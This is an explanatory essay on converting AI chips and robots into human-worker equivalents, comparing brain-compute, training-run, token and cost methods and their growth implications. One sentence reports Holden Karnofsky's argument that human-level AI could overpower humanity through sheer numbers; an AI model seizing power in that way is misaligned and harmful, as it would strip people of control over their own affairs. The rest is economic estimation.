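# How much human labour AI compute can replace, and how robot production affects the timing of an economic transition

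## Why would the number of AI workers matter for the economy?

Estimates of the AI workforce express computing hardware and robots as an equivalent number of human workers. Researchers use them to work out how fast an economy could grow once machines can do most of the work that people now do. They assume a date for the arrival of such machines rather than predicting it. They start with the world's stock of AI chips, calculate how many AI systems those chips can run at once, and compare each system's output with a person's. They do a similar calculation for robots.

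### The labour bottleneck

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, argues that labour limits economic growth. Companies can double their computing hardware in a year, which is far faster than the human population can grow. OpenAI's spending on this hardware, for example, rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch concludes that if AI can fully substitute for human workers, the workforce can grow many times faster than it does today, and perhaps the economy can too.

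*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by 80,000 Hours, uses a factory to explain why labour limits growth. The owner can reinvest profits in a second factory but not in a second population of workers, and the same staff spread across both factories will not make twice as many goods. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives labour a weight of 0.7 in production. On that assumption, doubling all tools and buildings while the number of workers stays fixed raises output by only about 23 per cent. Doubling the workers as well doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

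AI might make labour "accumulable", Erdil and Besiroglu's term for an input that people can increase by reinvesting output. Lathes are already accumulable in this sense, unlike lathe operators. For most of history, labour was slowly accumulable because more food supported more people, who produced more food and more ideas. Growth sped up during this period, from about 0.1 per cent a year in the farming era to over 1 per cent after the Industrial Revolution, according to 80,000 Hours. Then richer societies stopped using extra output to raise more children. Erdil and Besiroglu cite earlier work that dates this change to around 1900, and they argue that long-run economic growth since then should stay close to the maximum rate of population growth, on the order of 3 per cent a year. Machines that replace workers would restore the feedback loop, because extra output could be used to build more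 of them.

The argument depends on AI fully replacing human workers. 80,000 Hours points out that most economists who model AI treat it as a tool that makes human workers more productive, and a better tool doesn't remove the bottleneck of human labour. The analogy with population is also imperfect. When a country doubles its population, it gains consumers as well as workers, so each person can go on buying the same things as before. If the number of AIs doubles instead, the existing people must each consume twice as much, which may be harder to arrange without new kinds of goods. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection, but reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would already multiply output enormously and need no new technology, provided that resources allow it.

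The initial number of machine workers matters as well as how fast it grows. In a hypothetical economy with 100 human workers and one machine worker, where the machine workforce doubles every year, the total workforce grows by about 1 per cent in the first year and 39 per cent in the seventh. Estimating when economic growth would take off therefore requires both a count of machine workers and the growth rate of that count.

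### Chips, operations and agents

AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and the industry calls that capacity compute. One calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second (FLOP/s). The speed depends on how precise the numbers are, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones.

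Chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. A chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two H100-equivalents. Erdil and Besiroglu put the H100's peak at around 4,000 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that chips running a model deliver only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak.

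Companies split their hardware between research, training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to do jobs for customers. A count of AI workers should therefore be based only on the chips available for inference, which Epoch AI put at about 44 per cent of OpenAI's total in 2025. Companies choose this split and could change it quickly if running AI workers became more profitable than training their successors.

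Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Producing a token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses, so a given chip produces fewer tokens per second when it runs a larger model.

A model on its own can answer a question or summarise a document. To carry out a project, it needs an agent harness, which Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes as software that breaks the project into a series of tasks small enough for the model to handle. An agent is one continuously running session of a model in a harness, using tools to pursue a task.

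Agents repeatedly reread text they have already processed. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85 per cent of the tokens that agents consume on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, come from stored text. Rereading this text takes far less computation than processing new text, but it has to be kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, expensive memory attached to the chip. An agent deep in a long project can therefore fill a large share of a chip's memory while making modest use of its computing power. This means that a raw token count overstates the work agents do, and FLOP/s alone is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve.

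Epoch AI built an index to deal with this, described in the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. On this measure, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, equals eight H200s, which are close relatives of the H100. Its advantage in plain 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. The index measures potential throughput, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated figure.

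### From hardware to workers

With these units in hand, the conversion is a product of three quantities:

**AI workers = H100-equivalents used for inference × agents per H100-equivalent × human-equivalents per agent**

A human-equivalent is the amount of machine activity that does what one full-time person would do on the same tasks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100-equivalents, each supporting five agents, and each agent does 40 per cent of a full-time person's work. The company then has 2,000 human-equivalents, or AI workers. The 40 per cent figure is by far the hardest of the three to measure, since it covers everything that affects an agent's usefulness, including its speed, its error rate, the supervision it needs and its ability to run all night.

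The answer is the product of three rough estimates, so if each could be wrong by a factor of three, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 27.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The number of agents that a unit of hardware could support, for the fixed workload of the index, therefore rose by a factor of almost 1.8, an increase that chip counts alone would not show.

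A convenient way to compare such rates is the doubling time. For a quantity that grows by a factor *f* each year,

**doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln *f***

where ln is the natural logarithm. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Here ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 2.5 is 0.916, so sales double every 0.76 years, or about nine months. A human population growing at 3 per cent a year would need more than 23 years. The nine-month figure should not be read as a constant of nature: in 2023 the same quantity grew about sixfold.

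The effective workforce is the sum of human workers and human-equivalent AI and robot workers, with the machines counting only towards tasks they can do. A million AI workers that can only write software would greatly increase the supply of programmers but not the supply of nurses, so comparing them with the whole labour force would be misleading. That comparison becomes more reasonable as AI improves and can do a wider range of tasks.

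The sum also treats workers as interchangeable units that can be added together. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes work by the economist Phil Trammell on why this may fail in research. Millions of virtual researchers may run into limits on dividing a problem, coordinating the pieces and combining the results. The count is better read as a supply of labour than as a forecast of output.

### Why physical work needs its own count

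Most of what agents do happens on a screen. For physical work there is a parallel chain:

**Robot workers = robots in service × hours worked relative to a full-time person × output per hour relative to a person**

A robot that works 120 hours a week at half human speed does the work of one and a half people who each work 40 hours. This applies only to tasks the robot can do, so a welding robot can't replace a cleaner. Robots also need computing power, so the count of office agents must exclude the chips that control robots, to avoid counting them twice.

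Cognitive and physical workers are best counted separately because the two kinds of work depend on each other. 80,000 Hours imagines an economy with ever more AI and no robots, in which everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision. At that point another AI chip earns less than it costs to make, so companies stop buying them. The jobs that AI cannot do, many of them manual, become the bottleneck, and wages in them rise. Economists call the ease with which one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution. The lower it is between cognitive and physical labour, the sooner extra cognitive labour stops helping.

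Tamay Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Horsepower rose sharply, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and growth came from all of these together. Besiroglu expects very fast growth from AI, but he disputes the idea that cognitive labour alone would produce it.

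Digital workers and robots also differ in cost. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of a digital worker from computation and electricity, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the robot's body. They cite a price of around $100,000 each for industrial robots that do jobs such as spot welding, and expect prices to fall as production expands, though by an amount that is hard to predict. Software can be copied onto any available chips, but each new robot requires motors, metal and assembly, so there is no reason to expect the two workforces to grow at the same rate.

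### Three meanings of "singularity"

The term "economic singularity" loosely means a transition to growth many times faster than today's. People use it for at least three different outcomes.

In a **one-off rise in output**, which economists call a level effect, AI takes over a set of tasks, production climbs to a higher level, and growth then returns to roughly its old pace. Growth can still be very fast during the climb. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which AI adds at most nine times the existing input on each task, which caps output at ten times its starting level. If output took ten years to rise that far, it would grow by 26 per cent a year. If it took fifty years, it would grow by under 5 per cent a year, which many people would call a long boom.

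If machines can build more machines, the numbers of workers and tools grow together, and output keeps growing exponentially at a faster rate than before. Constant returns to scale are enough for this, without further inventions. At 30 per cent a year, a figure that recurs in this literature, output doubles about every 2.6 years until materials, energy or land run short.

If the growing population of machines also does research, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Each generation of workers is more productive than the last as well as more numerous, so every doubling takes less time than the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computing speed first doubles in two years. The digital researchers who run on those computers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months,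 then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

In some economic models, output does reach infinity in this way. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data and capital feed into each other until output becomes infinite by a finite date, although either alone would give only finite growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, and his analysis also weakens the mathematical case for it. Each round of improvement takes time, because a new system has to be designed, built and put to work. If that time has a minimum, however small, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so growth can keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. Ord is writing about AI capability, but the reasoning seems to apply more strongly to an economy, where each round includes building the solar panels, chip factories and robots that make the next ones.

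All three outcomes could meet the usual threshold for "explosive growth", which Erdil and Besiroglu set at world output 30 per cent above its highest level in any previous year. A single year above that threshold would not show which outcome was happening. An observer would have to wait to see whether the next doubling took longer than the last, the same time, or less.

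## How many workers does compute buy if the yardstick is the brain or a training run?

One early way of counting AI workers divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Another takes the chips that trained a model and calculates how many copies of it they could run. Both avoid the question of how many agents a chip can serve. They also require no data on how well agents do their jobs, so researchers could use them years before useful agents existed.

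### Dividing by the brain

The brain method needs only one division:

**AI workers = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s needed to match one brain**

The second number is hard to estimate. Later counts rely on the estimate in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four approaches to making the estimate.

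The approach Carlsmith trusts most estimates how much computation it would take to imitate the brain's signalling closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and an average synapse carries roughly 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers it plausible that a budget in this range is enough.

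Another approach starts with a part of the brain whose function can already be approximated in software, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight because it's unclear what the visual cortex is doing and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He treats the visual cortex as only weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

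Physics also limits how much computation the brain can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith thinks the compute needed to match the brain is unlikely to exceed this kind of limit, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. He mentions the fourth approach, which looks at how much information the parts of the brain can send each other, mainly to encourage further work.

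Overall, he thinks that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent.

Suppose a company can perform 10²⁵ FLOP a day. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP over the 86,400 seconds in a day, so the company can run about 116,000 such workers around the clock. They would do the work of about 347,000 people working eight hours a day.

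The number of workers is inversely proportional to the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the same company has 11.6 million round-the-clock workers, and at 10¹⁷ it has fewer than 1,200. Carlsmith finds this whole range plausible, so the brain method leaves the number of workers uncertain by a factor of about 10,000. At 10²¹, running a single worker would take more than eight such companies.

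By this method, an H100 chip running at its peak 8-bit speed would count as four brains. At the 5 to 30 per cent of peak that Epoch AI assumes, it would count as between a fifth of a worker and slightly more than one.

### Why a brain is a poor price tag

Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computation that would be enough, not the smallest amount that would do. He points out that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way, so a machine might do the same work with much less computation.

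The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write fluent prose with far less compute than the brain is estimated to use. It has 175 billion parameters, so producing a token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At roughly five tokens a second, about the speed at which people read, it uses less than 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, around 500 times less than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. GPT-3 could not have done an office job, but writing fluent prose takes up most of a person's attention. On other tasks, an AI can use more compute than the brain, because it has to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning to settle something a person sees at a glance.

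Carlsmith also assumes that a computer has enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep its processors busy, and he warns that these are often the real limits. He gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step because he had nowhere to store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so holding that much data would take 125,000 of them, although on Carlsmith's central estimate one or a few chips could do the arithmetic. A useful AI worker presumably doesn't need to store every synapse, but it may still run short of memory before it runs short of FLOP/s.

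### Reusing the training chips

The training-run method relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than using it once, rather than on a comparison with the brain. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and needs about 10¹⁰ to classify an image, so the computation used to train it could classify about a billion images. Similarly, a developer that has just trained a model to do a person's job already owns enough chips to run a great many copies of it.

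For language models, the number of copies follows from comparing the cost of training with the 2 FLOP per parameter that it takes to produce a token. Training costs about 6 for each token, because the model first processes the token, at a cost of 2, and then the training software works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, at a cost of about 4 more. So for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

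**training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D***

**compute to generate one token ≈ 2 × *N***

**tokens that the training compute could generate ≈ 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D***

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model needs more computation per token, but it also took proportionately more chips to train, so the computation used for training can always generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. If the model trained on *D* tokens over *T* days, and one worker's day corresponds to *w* tokens, the training chips can run about 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *w*) workers.

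If a model trained on 20 trillion tokens for 100 days, its chips could generate 60 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or 600 billion a day. At 240,000 tokens per worker-day, that is enough to run 2.5 million copies. Finishing the same training in 50 days would have required twice as many chips, which could run 5 million copies.

Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training one, but this calculation assumes they are equally efficient. Training processes many tokens at once, while a running model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If each chip does a third as much useful work when running the model as when training it, that cancels the factor of three and leaves the company with about 830,000 workers. Long projects reduce the number further because the model has to reread a large store of text.

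The bigger uncertainty is how many tokens an AI needs to do a day's work. An AI that has to correct its mistakes, or tries ten wrong approaches before finding the right one, might use 100 times as many tokens as the formula allows. The estimate would then fall from 2.5 million workers to 25,000.

### Hundreds of millions, or just millions?

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, contains an early estimate. Karnofsky argued that AI no smarter than people could overpower humanity through sheer numbers. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, and took its compute requirements from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses estimates of the brain's computation to predict how much computation training will take. He concluded that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies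 for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The result is so large mainly because the imagined training run is enormous. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running 300 million of them for a year takes about 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI projects that the largest training run possible before 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 50 times less.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), with a smaller number and a much earlier date. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, given the size of the chip clusters he expected by about 2027, and that each instance could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. According to Fortune (2026), he repeated the forecast of millions of instances working faster than humans in a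 January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which compared powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

The formula gives roughly "millions" of copies for a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Multiplying those millions by the extra speed can count the same computation twice. The 2.5 million copies in the example each produce tokens at a human worker's pace. To make copies run ten times faster, a company must give each one ten times as much computation, so it gets 250,000 fast workers and the same total output. Speed is valuable when a project's steps must be done in sequence, but it adds to the amount of labour only if the count of instances already assumes that each one runs fast.

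The rough agreement between the brain and training-run methods is less reassuring than it may seem, because the two are not independent. Cotra's report, which Karnofsky used, draws on Carlsmith's analysis of the brain. That analysis grew out of arguments that Amodei had suggested as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, though Carlsmith stresses that the conclusions are his own.

### One company, four answers

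Applying several methods to the same forecast shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a developer completes a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which requires its chips to deliver about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. Suppose also that one worker corresponds to 5.3 tokens a second, the average human reading speed.

| What the method assumes | Workers |
|---|---|
| Training compute buys as many generated tokens as it did for GPT-3 | 20,000 |
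| A worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, like Carlsmith's brain | 23 million |
| The company has about 100 million H100-equivalents, each generating 2.56 tokens a second | 49 million |
| A token costs no more to generate than it did with GPT-4 | 1.2 billion |

The lowest figure assumes GPT-3's ratio of training compute to compute per generated token. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the formula its training compute could generate about 900 billion. A far larger run would use far more data, and the number of copies would rise in proportion. With 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate rises from 20,000 workers to 1.3 million.

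The estimate of 49 million starts with the speed of actual chips. If an H100 running GPT-4 generates about 256 tokens a second, and the new model has 100 times as many parameters, each H100-equivalent might generate 2.56. This method partly accounts for memory limits because it uses an estimate of real output. Chips with faster memory could generate more, and if they used 50 per cent of their theoretical capacity instead of 15 per cent, the total would rise to about 165 million.

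The highest figure depends on the assumption that developers can make models much more capable without increasing the compute needed to run them. It also depends on an unconfirmed estimate that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters and uses them all for every token. If GPT-4 uses only a tenth of them at a time, the figure rises to 12 billion, more than the world's population.

These numbers reflect what forecasters could infer from GPT-3, GPT-4 and Epoch AI's 2024 projections, and are of little use for estimating the AI workforce of 2026. The chip-based method is the most informative of the four because it is the only one that starts from a rate at which hardware produces text. All four assume that an AI's tokens are as useful as a person's. If an AI needed 1,000 times as many tokens to do the same work, the estimate of 49 million workers would fall to 49,000.

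### Which chips would run the workers?

The training-run method counts only the chips that trained the model, and it's not obvious why it should exclude others. If one company had an AI that could do any remote job, each chip it rented would earn a skilled worker's income, so the company could outbid every other customer of the cloud providers and spend the profits on renting more chips. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whichever company won. Thieves might also copy the model and run it elsewhere. On this view, the relevant figure is the number of workers that most of the world's chips could run, and the training-run count applies only to the first few months.

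The takeover of the world's chips may be slower for several reasons. Long-term contracts tie up part of the supply, and the company earns its extra revenue only as customers decide to buy what its AI workers produce. Rival developers may keep their own chips. A government that built such a system might refuse, for security reasons, to run it on hardware it doesn't control. If two or three developers reach human-level AI at about the same time, the initial number of AI workers doubles or triples, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

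None of these obstacles prevents the workforce from growing beyond the original chips. Cold Takes treats several hundred million copies as a starting point because AI workers could earn money to buy or rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them. For a forecast of economic growth over several years, the training-run method therefore gives at best the size of the first generation. It may understate even that, because developers also own chips that serve existing customers.

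## How many workers does compute buy if the yardstick is tokens or cost?

The training-run method depends on how many tokens an AI needs for a day's work, which early forecasters could only guess. By 2025, researchers had records of the resources agents used on tasks that people had also done. Such records can be converted into a number of workers by dividing the tokens a company's chips can produce in a day by the tokens needed for a day's work, or by dividing a computing budget by the cost of an hour of AI work. A worker here means eight hours of work a day, so an AI that works at a human pace around the clock counts as three.

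### Tokens per working day

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) took the token approach in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for Epoch AI. They estimated how many people's work OpenAI's hardware could produce, considering only tasks that the company's GPT-5 model could already do.

They first estimated the supply of tokens. By their estimate, OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 480,000 of them for inference, enough for around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5's size isn't public, but they guessed it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, which takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At that rate, the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

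An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Businesses that connect their own software to the model might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Mixing the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

It is harder to say how many tokens make up a human working day. One option is to count words of thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 a minute. In eight hours, a person would think about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth the same as a token of human thought, but their relative worth varies with the job. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think through.

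The other option is to measure how many tokens the model uses to do the work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to agents. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to 2.4 to 24 million workers.

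Even that may be too generous. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people doing them know as little about the project as a new freelancer would. An employee who already knew the code would probably finish sooner, so an hour of work on these tasks may be worth less than an hour of that employee's time.

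Denain and colleagues combined both conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, well inside the METR range, so the thinking-speed conversion seems to have influenced it little. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's working population is hundreds of times larger.

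Epoch AI states that the brain method gives a number about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the article's figures for OpenAI's hardware differ by a factor of only 70. The brain method gives about 100,000 workers, and Epoch AI's estimate is 7 million. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, and the article's summary line refers to "tens of millions of digital workers", so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. Even 70 overstates the gap, because the 100,000 work around the clock and the 7 million work eight hours a day. With equal hours, the ratio is about 20.

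### Dollars per hour of work

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, reached a far smaller number by working out what a company could afford. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was writing around the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model seemed to show that an AI could solve harder problems if it spent much more computation on each one. If so, the first AI to match top human experts might be very expensive to run. The calculation is short:

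**$15 million an hour ÷ $300 an hour ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 workers**

The $15 million is a leading company's projected hourly compute budget for around 2027. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour, and Greenblatt assumed that this would triple every year. He used the whole budget, which leaves nothing for training new models or serving ordinary customers. A top human expert costs $300 an hour, so $15 million an hour would hire 50,000. Greenblatt then assumed that the AI costs ten times as much as the expert for the same work, which reduces the number to 5,000 at any given moment. The final factor of 4 accounts for the AI working nights and weekends, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them.

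So far the budget looks about right. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is about $4.5 million an hour, close to the $5.1 million you get by tripling OpenAI's 2024 spending twice. There is no similar evidence for the factor of 10, which Greenblatt chose as an illustration. If the AI cost a tenth as much as the expert, the same budget would buy 2 million workers.

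Greenblatt didn't expect the shortage to last. He estimated that GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper to run than GPT-4, which was about a year and a half older and perhaps equally capable. That works out to an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year. At 50-fold a year, 20,000 workers would become a million in twelve months. In a reply to a commenter, he said the shortage might plausibly last three months or less. That would require even faster progress, since a 50-fold annual gain less than triples the number of workers in three months.

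In *Compute as People*, the blogger Casey Milkweed used METR's experimental results to estimate that $80 of model use did about as much as 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 for each hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud cost about twice that per hour, so one H100 did an hour of expert work in about half an hour. Running around the clock, it would do as much work as six people working eight-hour days.

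Milkweed cites two METR papers. In one, more than 80 per cent of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer paid $143.61 an hour would have cost. That figure excludes the cost of failed runs. In the other, agents worked on AI research problems for eight hours at an average cost of $123, while METR paid its human experts about $1,855. These are costs per session, and the agents and experts may not have achieved the same results.

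Milkweed concluded that AI was still small. Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100-equivalents, could do 8 million hours of work every hour, when the world had roughly a billion knowledge workers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the global stock at 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. At Milkweed's rate, that stock could do the work of 90 million people on eight-hour days, if none of it were used for training and the agents could do every task.

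The price of chip time also matters. Milkweed's figures imply about $12 for an hour on an H100. OpenAI appears to pay far less, about $1.35 an hour, based on $13 billion a year spread over 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But the $6 a customer pays for an hour of AI work includes the seller's profit. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent within months. Milkweed divides one retail price by another, so the markups partly cancel out.

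A cost per worker converts to workers per chip as follows:

**workers per H100-equivalent = 24 × cost of a chip-hour ÷ cost of one worker's eight-hour day**

At $1.35 an hour, a chip costs about $32 per 24-hour day. If AI work costs $4 an hour, an eight-hour workday costs $32, so one chip does the work of one worker.

However, a model's hourly cost depends on the length of the task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, and still failed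 half the time. Ord suspects that the prices METR used for OpenAI's models were several times too high. Correcting them would lower all of GPT-5's costs by the same proportion, so two-hour tasks would still cost about nine times as much per hour as 45-minute ones.

### What the 2026 figures add

The closest thing to a measured cost for 2026 comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article by Nishball and colleagues. It estimates that its agents running Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.99 per million tokens. This is well below Anthropic's list price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, because the agents read about 300 tokens for every one they write, and over 90 per cent of what they read is stored text, which costs $0.50 per million. Based on the firm's examples, eight hours of an analyst's work takes very roughly $7 to $30 of tokens, or $1 to $4 an hour.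 SemiAnalysis is an enthusiastic customer, so its examples may well be favourable.

Most other figures from 2026 measure tokens or dollars per employee, not how much human work the AI did. Fortune (2026) reports that the most AI-intensive 1 per cent of firms in data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, spend about $7,200 per employee a month, or around $45 per hour worked. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that AI writes about 1 million tokens a day for each Meta employee, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers may spend would buy about 5 million. Both token estimates fall within the METR range of 0.8 to 8 million, but an engineer who uses 5 million tokens a day doesn't necessarily get a second engineer's work from them.

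Token use can also rise much faster than the work done. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median active user in the company's engineering department generated 27 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 56-fold in research and 13-fold in the legal department. The engineers' output is very unlikely to have grown 27-fold over the same period.

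01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates the world's AI workforce at 6.8 million in early 2026. One of its three methods calculates how many AI workers the AI companies' combined revenue, about $90 billion a year, could pay for. It assumes each worker writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 a second throughout a 160-hour working month. The chips may be able to run far more workers than that revenue could pay for.

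A better update to the token method comes from Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, could generate at the end of 2025. Running the open model Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as when an agent is deep in a long project. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day, the lower rate would supply between 5 and 54 million workers. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's computing power, or some 6 million H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent would supply between one and nine workers.

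### Workers per chip

The table puts the methods on one scale and adds the brain method and the chip-speed version of the training-run method for comparison. The rows that start from dollars use $1.35 per chip-hour, except Milkweed's, which keeps the Amazon price.

| Method | What one worker needs | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | 165 |
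| Epoch AI, METR tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 5 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, combined median | about 2.7 million tokens a day | 15 |
| Milkweed | half an H100-hour per hour of work | 6 |
| Blackwell chips with long requests | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 1 to 9 |
| Analyst tasks, from Nishball and colleagues | $7 to $30 a day | 1 to 5 |
| Training run, from chip speed | 5.3 tokens a second | 1.5 |
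| Brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, from Ord | $13 to $120 an hour | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| Greenblatt | $3,000 an hour | 0.002 |

The highest figure is nearly 100,000 times the lowest. Converting Epoch AI's median to dollars helps show why. At $1.35 an hour each, 480,000 chips cost about $16 million a day, or about $2.20 for each of the 7 million workers. That is 28 cents per hour of work, while Greenblatt's estimate is $3,000. The two estimates differ almost entirely in how much computation an hour of work takes, and they cover different work. Epoch AI's is for mostly self-contained tasks that GPT-5 could already do, while Greenblatt's is for the first AI able to replace a top researcher. Both could be right, since the same chips might supply millions of workers for easy tasks and only thousands for the hardest.

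Some of the spread comes from the difference between what tokens cost to produce and what they sell for. Epoch AI puts the cost of an hour-long task done by GPT-5 at $1 to $10, using the list price of $10 per million tokens. The article's estimates of chips and tokens imply that OpenAI was producing a million tokens for about 82 cents. A count based on list prices therefore gives about a twelfth as many workers as one based on the chips.

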